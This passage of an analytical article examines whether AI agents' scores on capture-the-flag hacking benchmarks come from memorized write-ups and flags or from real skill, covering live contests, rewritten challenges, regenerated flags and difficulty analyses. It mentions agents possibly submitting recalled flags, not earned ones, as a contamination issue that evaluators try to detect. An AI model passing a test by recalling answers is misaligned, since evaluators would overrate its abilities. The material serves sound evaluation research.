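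The effect of adding a write-up to the prompt doesn't measure how much a model has memorized. The write-up is complete and easy to use, while the model may remember a solution only partly or only in some attempts. If the write-up has little effect, the model may already remember the solution, may be skilled enough not to need it, or may be unable to carry it out.

These experiments also don't explain how an agent solves challenges without any help. D-CIPHER had 68 solves on NYU CTF Bench before it had web search, and each could have come from skill, memory or both. Adding more solutions can't separate skill from memory in these cases, because the agent already succeeds on those challenges.

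## Old challenges compared with live competitions

Challenges in a live competition have no published solutions for an agent to remember or look up. Lee and colleagues ran the same agents in five live competitions and on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Memorization could explain that gap, but so could harder challenges in the live competitions.

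### Six agents on one team account

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two scaffolds, EnIGMA (which has interactive tools) and D-CIPHER (which has a separate planning model). Separate accounts for these six agents would have added six teams to each public scoreboard and distorted the human rankings. A single shared account would have spoiled the test, because a challenge solved by one agent would have been marked as solved for the others.

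CTFusion puts a relay program between the agents and the competition's server. Each agent works in its own isolated container. The first time any agent finds a challenge's flag, the relay forwards it to the server. The relay checks later submissions for that challenge locally and returns the result only to the agent that submitted. Each agent therefore has its own record of solved challenges, while the scoreboard shows one team that solves each challenge at most once.

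CTFusion works with CTFd, a hosting platform that at least 45 of 192 online competitions used between January and August 2025. Lee and colleagues chose five international events on CTFd, all from July and August. Their percentages imply 176 live challenges, compared with 180 old ones. In both settings, agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. The live events lasted only two or three days, which was too short to repeat the runs often enough for reliable confidence intervals.

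### Whether the live challenges were harder

Chance is unlikely to explain why the six agents did worse on this set of live challenges. Even if all six had always succeeded or failed together, so that each challenge counted as only one observation, the 8.2-point difference would still be about 2.6 standard errors.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime gives to events when it ranks teams. A weight reflects participation, placements and a community vote. The weights average 31.6 for the old events and 39.6 for the live ones. They interpret this as broadly comparable difficulty, with the live events somewhat harder. The live average depends heavily on UIUCTF (69) and SekaiCTF (55), since the other three live events each have a weight of about 25.

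The weights predict the agents' results poorly. All six agents solved something at UIUCTF, which had the highest weight, but only one earned a rank at SekaiCTF, so the other five presumably solved nothing there. SekaiCTF supplied 37 of the 176 live challenges. Without it, the live success rate would be as high as 7.8%.

The old challenges, which come from the qualifying and final rounds of New York University's contest, give another reason for doubt. The two kinds of round have almost the same average weight (31.8 and 31.4), but 6.5% of attempts succeeded on qualifying-round challenges and only 3.4% on finals challenges. A difference in difficulty that the weights don't measure may roughly halve an agent's success rate. Exposure could also explain part of the gap, because fewer teams play in a final and they may publish fewer write-ups.

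A single weight for a whole event is also a poor guide to its easiest challenges, and an agent that solves 6% of an event is solving only those. Two events with the same weight could produce very different scores if one had ten beginners' puzzles and the other had two.

The spending limit could widen the gap further. On the old challenges, 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent had spent its $3 budget. If the live challenges took more work, the same limit would have stopped more attempts that were on course to succeed. Harder challenges and a small budget would then produce a gap without any memorization. Rerunning both sets with a larger budget would test this, since a gap caused by the limit should narrow.

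Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive because they can't separate difficulty from contamination. Their conclusion that static benchmarks inflate success rates is stronger than this comparison can support.

### EnIGMA's lead on old and live challenges

Comparing the two scaffolds allows a different test. EnIGMA beat D-CIPHER on the old challenges with the same three models. If its advantage came mainly from drawing out memorized solutions, the lead should disappear on live challenges. A difference-in-differences calculation compares EnIGMA's lead on the old challenges with its lead on the live ones. The solve counts below are calculated from the percentages that Lee and colleagues report.

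| Model | Old, EnIGMA | Old, D-CIPHER | Live, EnIGMA | Live, D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 88 of 540 (16.3%) | 68 of 540 (12.6%) | 38 of 528 (7.2%) | 28 of 528 (5.3%) |

- EnIGMA's lead on old challenges = (88 − 68)/540 = 3.7 points
- EnIGMA's lead on live challenges = (38 − 28)/528 = 1.9 points
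- difference in differences = 3.7 − 1.9 = 1.8 points

EnIGMA's lead over D-CIPHER in points was half as large in live competitions as on the old set. Its relative lead was slightly larger live, where it solved 1.36 times as many challenges as D-CIPHER, compared with 1.29 times on the old set.

If the two sets were equally hard, the 1.8 points would estimate the interaction between elicitation and exposure. But if the live challenges were harder and cut both agents' scores by the same factor, the lead in points would shrink even without memorization, while the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would also stay the same if exposure raised both agents' scores on the old set by the same factor. The calculation can therefore test whether EnIGMA's advantage depends on exposure, but it can't show how much exposure helped both agents. Milner and colleagues also point out that the comparison describes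 groups of attempts and doesn't reveal which challenges an agent solved without relying on memorization.

The numbers are also too small to settle even the narrower question. If all the results were independent, the standard error of the 1.8-point difference would be

√(0.163 × 0.837/540 + 0.126 × 0.874/540 + 0.072 × 0.928/528 + 0.053 × 0.947/528) ≈ 0.026

The 95% range is about −3.3 to +6.9 points. EnIGMA's proportional advantage on live challenges could be from 40% smaller to 83% larger than on old ones. Neither lead is clearly different from zero by itself.

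This range is approximate because the results are not independent. Both scaffolds faced the same challenges, so their scores probably rose and fell together, and accounting for that would narrow the range. Three models also attempted each challenge, so the totals count each challenge more than once, and correcting for this would widen the range.

The constant ratio also depends on one model, GPT-4.1, which accounts for eight of EnIGMA's ten extra live solves. With Claude, the two scaffolds tied. Without GPT-4.1, the ratio would be 1.26 on old challenges and 1.11 on live ones, which looks more like an advantage that fades on new material. Lee and colleagues would have needed about 16 times as much data on both sides, or roughly 80 live events of this size, to reliably detect a difference of 1.8 points.

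Attempt logs for the old challenges record 90 successful attempts by EnIGMA and 68 by D-CIPHER, close to the totals in the table. D-CIPHER seems to have relied more on retries. If each agent made all three attempts at every challenge it never solved, EnIGMA failed only 9 times before solving its 88 challenges, while D-CIPHER failed 85 times before solving its 68. With one attempt per challenge, EnIGMA's lead would have been much larger, so the size of a scaffold gain can depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. The paper has no matching breakdown for the live events.

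### Results from other live events

Lee and colleagues' live scores come from only three models, run on small budgets in the summer of 2025. Other entrants have published results from live events since early 2025, with varying amounts of human help. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, including two network-defense contests that are not CTFs. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) collects results from several others. *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that the organizers of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, and the Korean university KAIST entered an agent in the contest's final in July 2026. The agent was an invited guest, and its placing did not affect the prizes.

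| Event | Entry | Result | Human role during the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March 2025 | Claude | 32 of 41 solved; 297th of 10,460 teams | Staff entered some challenges by hand |
| AI vs Humans, March 2025 | Claude | 19 of 20 solved; 30th of 161 | None after a researcher started it |
| PlaidCTF, April 2025 | Claude | None solved | Not stated |
| DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Claude | None solved | Not stated |
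| Airbnb's contest, June 2025 | Claude | 15 of 30 solved; 39th of about 180 | Not stated |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | CAI | 20 of 62 solved; 859th of 8,129 | None; autonomous agent |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Veria Labs | All 52 solved; 1st of 688 | A human team built and ran the agent |
| Codegate final, July 2026 | KAIST's agent | 18th of 21 | None |

Within about a month, Claude solved 95% of the challenges at one event and none at two others. None of these challenges had a published solution, so difficulty alone can evidently produce a much larger difference in scores than the one between Lee and colleagues' old and live sets.

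Results from CAI, an agent built by Alias Robotics, allow a similar comparison. CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs Humans, a contest that Palisade Research ran with the training company Hack The Box, but fewer than a third at the broader Cyber Apocalypse. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) calls contests of this type a solved game for well-engineered agents and cites a later result of 41 flags out of 45. The Cyber Apocalypse score shows how much such a claim depends on the contest chosen.

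These events also show gains from elicitation on challenges that no model could have memorized. At picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher pasted challenges into a chat window, and much faster once it had Kali Linux. The remaining challenges may have differed between these periods, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled ablation. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges, while the other agents in the same evaluation solved between two and five. CAI's team had spent about 500 hours on its system, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, while another team had spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing agents. The agents may also have used different models, so the extra engineering probably explains only part of CAI's lead.

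By spring 2026, agents could solve almost every challenge at some live events. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) gives a player's account of BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with mostly easy and medium challenges. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, and the top ten teams had automated the whole process. A year earlier, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. The player solved almost every challenge by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line prompt and occasionally steering it. Veria Labs won by running several models on each challenge at once, with another model passing useful findings between them.

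Agents no longer struggle much with unpublished challenges at this level, as results on AISI's private tasks also suggest. Scores on the old NYU challenges have risen as well. Shapira cites an April 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 118 of the 200 challenges (59%) in a scaffold based on D-CIPHER. Lee and colleagues had recorded 10.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in D-CIPHER, though the two studies' set-ups differed. Agents also improved greatly on fresh challenges over the same period, so greater skill could explain most of this rise. Exposure didn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-5.2 solved only 27 of the 200 in the same study as Opus 4.5.

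Agents still struggled with harder events in the first half of 2026. Include Security reported in April that agents could not solve most challenges at contests such as hxp and DEF CON without help. But autonomous agents had apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges the previous December. At Codegate, KAIST's agent was 7th about four hours into the 24-hour final, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, but finished 18th. The organizers also ranked it against the junior division, for players under 19, where it placed second. A placing depends on the other competitors, so it is hard to compare with a solve rate on an old test set.

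The teams that agents compete against now use AI as well. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that skill in combining several AI models decided who won Codegate. Debono argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the leaderboards of standard CTFs increasingly measure how many tokens a team can afford. If that's right, a team's rise up a 2026 leaderboard may be an elicitation gain from a larger budget, with no prior exposure to the challenges.

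### Matching challenges across a training cutoff

An evaluator can also compare old and new challenges without entering a competition, by sorting them by whether they appeared before or after a model's training cutoff. Cybench's tasks split almost evenly around the cutoff of most of the models first tested on it, but with only about 20 tasks on each side, the comparison would be very imprecise. For a model that solves 15% of the tasks, the difference in solve rates would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

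Comparing two models with different cutoffs removes some of the effect of difficulty. Let A be the model with the earlier cutoff and B the model with the later one. B may have seen solutions to challenges from between the two cutoffs, whereas A can't have. Neither can have seen solutions to challenges that appeared after both. Then

exposure effect ≈ (B's lead on challenges between the cutoffs) − (B's lead on challenges after both)

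If B led by 20 points on the first group and 12 on the second, the estimate would be 8 points. This assumes that B's greater skill adds the same number of points in both groups. It won't if one group is harder, because B can't lead by much in a group where both models fail almost every challenge.

Lee and colleagues' five events could now supply the first group. GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, so it can't have memorized solutions from summer 2025, but a model trained on 2026 data might have. An evaluator with copies of the challenges could rerun GPT-4.1 on them without web access, as often as necessary, to compute the confidence intervals that the live events didn't allow.

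The two groups of challenges would still need to be equally hard. The closest matches would be challenges from the same category and contest series, ideally by the same authors, on which similar human teams had similar success in the same time. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes part of such a set-up, in which four autonomous agents received the same challenges and information as human teams, so human results can indicate how hard each challenge is.

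However, human results are no longer a fixed standard. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a competition described in Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, included AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge that year, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The challenges and entrants also changed, so the data can't show how much of the increase came from AI.

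This drift would bias a before-and-after comparison toward finding memorization. If a quarter of teams solved a challenge in 2019 without AI and a quarter solved another in 2026 with it, the newer challenge is probably harder. Agents would then do worse on the new one, and an evaluator who treated the two as equally hard could mistake the difference for memorization of the old one. Challenge authors add to the bias when they try to anticipate what the next model can do, as Include Security says they increasingly must. New challenges may then be harder for agents in particular, even when people find them no harder than before.

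Teams competing without AI provide a steadier measure of challenge difficulty. EPFL (2026) allowed no language models in the final of its LakeCTF contest, but ten teams are too few to rate challenges precisely. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI competed on the same 36 challenges, according to Shapira. Help Net Security reports that a human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32. The human-only solve rates could help match these challenges to older ones of similar difficulty.

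Random assignment would remove the need for matching. An organization could write a set of challenges, publish write-ups for a randomly chosen half and keep the rest private. Once developers had trained new models on the published half, the difference in solve rates between the halves would estimate the effect of exposure, because difficulty would differ only by chance. Running a weak and a strong agent on both halves would fill all four cells of the table that separates elicitation from exposure. The set would have to be large, because with 100 challenges in each half and a solve rate of around 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points.

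## Rewritten versions of known challenges

Live competitions keep published solutions away from an agent, but their challenges may be harder than the old ones. An evaluator can instead keep an old challenge and rewrite its details without changing how to solve it. A lower score on the rewritten version may mean that the agent relied on memorized details, or only that the new version takes more work.

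### How Evolve-CTF rewrites a challenge

Honarvar and colleagues wrote Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns one Python challenge into 24 versions, including the original. They applied it to 16 challenges and ran 13 configurations of nine models five times on every version. Each of the 24,960 runs allowed up to 200,000 tokens and three attempts to submit the flag.

The lightest change renames the program's variables, functions and classes. Other changes insert loops, conditionals or functions that have no effect, or irrelevant comments. A combined version uses all four kinds of insertion but less of each, so the file is about as long as it would be with one. The heaviest change uses PyObfuscator, a separate program that renames everything, encrypts the text and compresses the file. An agent then has to unpack the code before reading it.

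An invented example shows the lighter changes. This script prints a flag if the user types the right password:

```python
stored = "}pilut{galf"
password = input()
if password == "heron":
    print("".join(reversed(stored)))
```

The rewritten script has new names, a loop that never runs, a condition that is never true and a misleading comment:

```python
node_buffer = "}pilut{galf"
for k in range(len(node_buffer) - 11):
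    node_buffer = node_buffer.upper()
# Close the database connection
queue_size = input()
if len(node_buffer) < 0:
    queue_size = "crane"
if queue_size == "heron":
    print("".join(reversed(node_buffer)))
```

Both scripts print flag{tulip} when the user types "heron", and a player can solve each one by finding the password in the code. Evolve-CTF runs the challenge's original solution on every version to confirm that the solution still works.

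### Small and large drops

The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, across all models and challenges.

| Version | Solved | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7% to 99.3% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 95.8% to 98.9% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 95.1% to 98.9% |
| Conditionals inserted | 95.1% | 93.0% to 97.2% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% | 91.9% to 96.8% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 85.4% to 91.5% |
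| All four inserted | 64.0% | 58.9% to 69.2% |
| Renamed, all four inserted | 55.7% | 50.3% to 61.1% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% | 22.8% to 33.9% |

Renaming lowered the score by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The drop should have been larger if agents had been recalling solutions because they recognized the names in the code. But Evolve-CTF edits only the Python source, so a model could still recognize a challenge from its description or the structure of its code.

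Used separately, the four kinds of insertion lowered scores by 9.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 1.0 points, or 17.1 in total. Together, in a file of similar length, they lowered scores by 34 points. Renaming also had a larger effect in cluttered code, where it lowered scores by another 8.3 points, probably because meaningful names help an agent tell the original code from the padding.

### More work or less memory

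The large drops don't show that the original scores depended on memorization. Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit, and only 1.1% ended because the agent submitted three wrong flags. The paper's scores imply that about 85% of the failures were on obfuscated versions, so the 97.9% mostly describes those. But even if all the failures that didn't end at the token limit had been on the two versions with all four insertions, nearly three-quarters of the failures on those versions would still have ended there.

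Agents also made about twice as many tool calls on the combined version (8,776) as on the original (4,440) or the renamed version (4,535). Much of the increase came from commands that search a file or print part of it, which suggests that agents were looking for the relevant code among the padding. On the obfuscated versions, successful agents typically noticed that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one failed run, DeepSeek V3.2 made a syntax error in that script and used most of its budget before it produced a correct one.

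*VAST* (Wan, 2026) provides evidence that extra work can cause a drop this large without any loss of memorized details. VAST generates web-security tasks and randomizes their surface details each time a task restarts. It can also put extra steps, such as session checks and business rules, in front of the same vulnerability. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven of nine tasks without the extra steps and none of the nine with most of those steps added. The details were new in both conditions, so recognizing them can't explain the difference.

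Rewritten challenges therefore need to be tested at several token limits. Honarvar and colleagues' limit was 1/250 of the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed on its unpublished tasks, where scores kept rising with more tokens. If agents reached about 98% on the rewritten challenges with a higher limit, that would show they could solve them even when the code looked unfamiliar. If the score stayed near 56%, the agents might have relied on memory to solve the originals, or the new code might be too hard for them.

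Applying the same changes to unpublished challenges would help decide between those explanations:

excess drop = (drop on published challenges) − (drop on unpublished challenges)

If rewriting lowered the score by 42 points on published challenges and by 35 on unpublished ones, only the extra 7 points could reflect memorization. This assumes that rewriting added equal difficulty to both sets.

### The flag stayed the same

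Honarvar and colleagues describe no change to the flags. Their edits preserve what each program does, so a correct solution should still produce the published flag. A model that had memorized the flag could have submitted it without reading the code, no matter how heavily Evolve-CTF had rewritten that code.

Agents would have scored much higher on the obfuscated challenges if they had reliably recalled the flags. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied script, and agents solved them in nearly every version. If they always solved those three, they succeeded in only about 12% of runs on the other 13 after obfuscation. They could still have had weaker memories of flags that they never submitted, since they rarely used up their three submissions on guesses.

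The choice of challenges limits how far this result extends. Honarvar and colleagues wanted challenges that models could already solve, because rewriting an unsolved one would reveal little. In a pilot test, Claude and OpenAI models reliably solved 19 of the 20 suitable Python challenges in InterCode-CTF but only 2 of the 18 in Cybench. After removing some InterCode-CTF challenges with technical problems, they kept 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench.

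Models probably have enough skill to solve most of those easy challenges without remembering them. Memorization could matter more on hard challenges, where a write-up may supply an idea the model wouldn't have found on its own. That idea would still work after every change Evolve-CTF makes.

### Changing the challenge's name and description

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the names and descriptions of challenges, which Evolve-CTF left unchanged. They used 88 reverse-engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from the NYU benchmark. They renamed challenges by hand in one test and paraphrased the descriptions by hand in another, without altering the program files. They tested each model only on challenges it had solved in an earlier run.

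| Model | picoCTF, new name | picoCTF, new description | NYU, new name | NYU, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

Each baseline is 100% because the researchers kept only the challenges that the model had solved. With one attempt per challenge, some of those solves were lucky, and the model would fail a few on a second run even if the challenges were unchanged. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 challenges and a 30% chance of solving each of another 20. It should solve about 24 on the first run and about 18 of those 24 on the second. That is 75%, the same score GPT-5 got with new descriptions on the NYU set. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would show how much of the drop came from luck. Honarvar and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning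 the original versions after choosing their challenges.

Luck would also explain why the drops were larger on the NYU set. Its challenges are harder, so more of the solves were probably uncertain. Memorized flags would have caused larger drops on picoCTF instead, judging by another test in the same paper. Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only the challenge descriptions, with no files or tools, and asked for the flags. Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%), and no model produced an NYU flag exactly.

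That test is stricter than the one Turtayev and colleagues used on InterCode-CTF, because a model without tools can't work on the files. Benkraouda and colleagues also counted partial matches, which are answers that shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had partial matches on 25.9% of the picoCTF challenges. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because many flags contain words related to the challenge, and a model can guess some of those words.

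### New flags

If a rewritten challenge keeps its old flag, a model could still take the simplest shortcut, which is to submit the flag from memory. The table shows what a model could still use from memory after each kind of change.

| What the evaluator changes | What a model could still use |
|---|---|
| Names or padding in the code | The flag and the method |
| The challenge's name and description | The flag and the method, if the model recognizes the files |
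| The flag | The method, including a complete attack script |
| The flag and the keys or other parameters | The method, adapted to the new values |
| The vulnerability, so that the solution changes | General techniques |

Contest organizers used new flags to catch cheating before anyone tested language models this way. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues) describes how picoCTF 2014 generated many instances of the same challenge with different flags. If a team submitted a flag from another team's instance, the organizers could tell that it had copied the answer.

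An evaluator could look for the same sign in a model. If an agent submits the published flag after the evaluator has replaced it, the agent probably remembered it or looked it up. Counting these submissions would measure flag recall directly, even in runs where the agent later solved the challenge properly. The evaluator would first have to remove every copy of the old flag from the files and regenerate any encrypted message or compiled program that contained it.

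In the CTF-Dojo experiment described earlier, Zhuo and colleagues gave some challenges new flags along with other changes. Like Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-V3 solved more challenges in the changed environments (217) than in the unchanged ones (156). Zhuo and colleagues don't give separate results for the challenges that received new flags, so gains from the repaired set-ups could be offsetting solves lost because recalled flags no longer worked.

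### New parameters

A generator can change the numbers in a challenge as well as the flag. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduces one called Random-Crypto. It picks one of 50 types of cryptography challenge, chooses random keys or other parameters, and encrypts a random flag. A language model adds a short background story. For a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount, the generator draws a new shift between 1 and 25. A remembered answer is then useless, although a player who knows the method can still apply it.

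Muzsai and colleagues tested five models on 50 generated challenges, with and without the ability to run Python code. The table gives pass@8 without hints for four of the models.

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 34% |
| o3 | 32% | 92% |

The 60-point rise for o3 is a large elicitation gain on challenges whose flags it could not have memorized. Python and a higher token limit both contributed. The runs with Python allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096, and the lower limit often cut o3's reasoning short. The gain also depended on retries. With Python, o3 solved 92% of the challenges at least once in eight attempts, but only 38% in five or more of the eight.

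A model can learn how a generator's challenges work even when each challenge has new parameters. Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on easy Random-Crypto challenges, and its pass@8 on new ones rose to between 88% and 90%. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives the starting score as 35% in one place and implies 10% in another. The best result on picoCTF after this training was only 18%, a gain of about 11 points, although most of those challenges included files the agent handled poorly. The model had learned methods that worked with new keys and flags, which counts as skill by the earlier criterion, but much of that skill seems to have been specific to the generator.

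Training can also help with techniques a model has not practised. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that hides new flags in fresh Linux systems using 155 techniques, such as storing the flag in a file's metadata. Training Qwen3-8B on these tasks raised its solve rate on 15 held-out skills from 11.6% to 43.6%. Flag recall can't explain that gain, because every flag was new.

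VAST shows how much knowing a generator's common structure can help. Three models together succeeded in 12 of 90 runs when given only the task's basic interface description. A general hint raised this to 14, and a guide to the tasks' shared procedure raised it to 76. A model that had learned the procedure in training might gain a similar advantage on every new instance. Wan therefore treats randomization as a way to reduce the effect of exposure without proving that a benchmark is free of it.

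Generated challenges also need checking. After auditing the code, Wan withdrew 7 of VAST's 88 original task designs, some because they didn't run the kind of attack they were supposed to test. Muzsai and colleagues solved at least one instance of each challenge type by hand. For unix-ctf, Bradway and colleagues automatically tested whether a script could recover each hidden flag and whether a simple text search would reveal it. Of 750 attempts to create a task, 656 passed.

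A generator also lets an evaluator measure memorization of particular challenges without matching them by hand. Muzsai and colleagues have published their challenges, so later models may have seen them in training. An evaluator could run such a model on 1,000 published challenges and 1,000 new ones with the same mix of types and difficulty. Because the two sets would be equally hard on average, any score advantage on the published set would estimate the benefit of having seen those exact challenges. With a solve rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points.

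## Breaking scores down by difficulty

Evaluators can sort the challenges in existing results by difficulty and see where the score rose, without the new runs that rewriting a challenge or entering a live competition requires. Elicitation and memorization should raise the score at different difficulty levels, as long as the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on what models have memorized.

### Where each cause should raise the score

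Extra attempts are the easiest form of elicitation to work out. If an agent has a chance p of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, allowing five attempts instead of one adds

G(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^5 − p

This gain is largest where its slope is zero:

5(1 − p)^4 − 1 = 0, so p = 1 − (1/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.33

Allowing five attempts instead of one helps most on challenges that the agent solves 33% of the time in a single attempt. Its success rate on these rises to almost 87%, a gain of about 53 percentage points. The gain is only 4 points on a challenge that it solves 1% of the time, and 10 points on one that it solves 90% of the time. With more attempts, the largest gain shifts to harder challenges. For k attempts, it occurs at a single-attempt success rate of p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)), which is 0.23 for ten attempts and 0.11 for thirty.

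However, sorting challenges by the agent's own success rate doesn't show what caused a gain, because retries help just as much when the agent recalls a flag one time in three as when it works out the solution one time in three. The evaluator has to sort them by something independent of the agent, such as how long people take to solve them. The hypothetical agent below solves a challenge that takes people t minutes with probability 1/(1 + t/10), so it succeeds half the time on ten-minute challenges. In the third column, it has a one-in-ten chance of recalling the flag of any challenge. In the fourth, better elicitation raises its success rate on twenty-minute challenges to one half.

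| Human time | Skill only | With recall | With better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 hours | 1.6% | 11% | 3.2% |

Better elicitation helps most on challenges of medium difficulty. Recall makes the largest proportional difference on the hardest challenges, where it multiplies the success rate by seven. For a set of 20 ten-hour challenges, the expected number of solves is about one-third by skill alone and more than two with recall.

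One surprising solve is weak evidence of memorization, because how hard a task is for people doesn't closely predict how hard it is for agents. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. Several surprising solves, all on challenges with published write-ups, would be harder to explain by skill.

### Four ways to measure difficulty

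Zhang and colleagues found that first solve time, the fastest human team's time in the contest, predicted their agents' results on Cybench well. Without hints, the agents solved none of the tasks with a first solve time above 11 minutes, and solved 73% of the other tasks at least once.

That sharp limit is also evidence against lookup. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o a web search tool and three attempts per task, Claude solved 20% of the tasks, compared with 17.5% without search, and GPT-4o's score fell from 17.5% to 15%. Neither solved a task above the 11-minute mark. Copying a flag takes no longer for a 24-hour challenge than for a 2-minute one, so agents that often found write-ups should have solved some of the harder tasks.

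Memorization doesn't explain the 2024 results well either. Excluding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data was more recent, nearly all successful runs were on tasks released after the model's training cutoff. But the newer tasks probably came mostly from one contest, Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024, which may have had more easy tasks.

First solve time is useful because it comes from real competition and, for older contests, from people working without AI. But it describes the fastest team, not a typical expert, and it depends on how many strong teams entered. Teams also split up to work on several challenges at once, so the time before a solve may include work on other challenges. Zhang and colleagues therefore hesitate to compare times from different contests.

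They are more critical of the points organizers assign. They judge Cell, a task with the highest difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench, comparable to a Cybench task that the fastest team solved in 45 minutes. The fastest teams took many hours to solve Cybench's hardest tasks.

Unpublished challenges have no contest records, so evaluators need expert solve times. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and used expert estimates for the others. Experts work at different speeds, and an estimate can be less accurate than a timing. If an estimate is too long, an ordinary solve will look suspicious. The CTFtime weights that Lee and colleagues used are even less precise because each describes a whole event.

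The easiest measure to collect is how often other models solve a challenge. It needs no human data, but it is circular when some of the solves come from memory, because a challenge looks easier the more models have memorized its solution. Suppose the fastest team took ten hours to solve a challenge that later became famous, and seven out of ten models now recall its flag. Its solve rate is 70%, so the evaluator will classify it as easy. When an eleventh model recalls the flag too, the solve will look like routine success on an easy challenge.

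### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues produced the most detailed breakdown of CTF scores by difficulty so far, using model solve rates. They analyzed ten models on AISI's 71 challenges, most or all of them unpublished, and separated progress into three parts. Reach is the share of challenges that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, which excludes single lucky solves. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs on the challenges within its reach. Reliability is the share of its attempts on those challenges that succeed.

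For reach, they fitted the equation

u = α + β₁g + β₂π + β₃gπ + error

where u is 1 if a challenge is within a model's reach and 0 if it isn't. The variable g is the model's release date, on a scale that puts the oldest and newest models one unit apart. The variable π is the median solve rate of the other models on that challenge, so a higher value means an easier challenge. The researchers subtracted the average from both variables, which makes β₁ the effect of a newer model on a challenge of average difficulty.

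They found β₁ = +0.488 and β₃ = −0.760. The positive sign means that later models have more challenges within reach. On a challenge of average difficulty, the newest model is about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to succeed at least twice. The negative sign means that this advantage grows as challenges get harder:

- solve rate 30 points below average: 0.488 + 0.760 × 0.3 ≈ 0.72
- solve rate 30 points above average: 0.488 − 0.760 × 0.3 ≈ 0.26

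Part of this pattern was unavoidable, because all ten models had the same 27 challenges within reach and later models could add new ones only from the other 44.

Reliability follows the same pattern, with coefficients of +0.218 and −0.977. Efficiency is measured as the base-10 logarithm of tokens, so the main coefficient of −0.599 means that the newest model needs about 75% fewer tokens than the oldest on a challenge of average difficulty. The interaction is +0.766. The equation in the paper's appendix implies that a positive interaction means larger savings on harder tasks, because a low solve rate makes the total effect more negative, but the appendix describes it as larger savings on easier tasks. This interaction was less stable when the researchers kept only the challenges that every model could solve.

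Looser token limits and memorization are both unlikely explanations for these gains, as they were for the same models' overall success rates. The two signs alone couldn't establish this, because memorization could produce the same signs on a public test set. Newer models would have read more write-ups, and the hard challenges would again be the only ones with room for improvement.

McFadyen and colleagues left out the model under study when they calculated difficulty for reach and reliability, so that its solves would not affect both its own results and the difficulty ratings. This wouldn't remove the circularity on a public set, where the other models may have memorized the same solutions. AISI has human times for its narrow suite and could probably repeat the analysis using them.

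### Time horizons on public challenges

Time horizons do use human times. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. For each model, the method fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − log t)))

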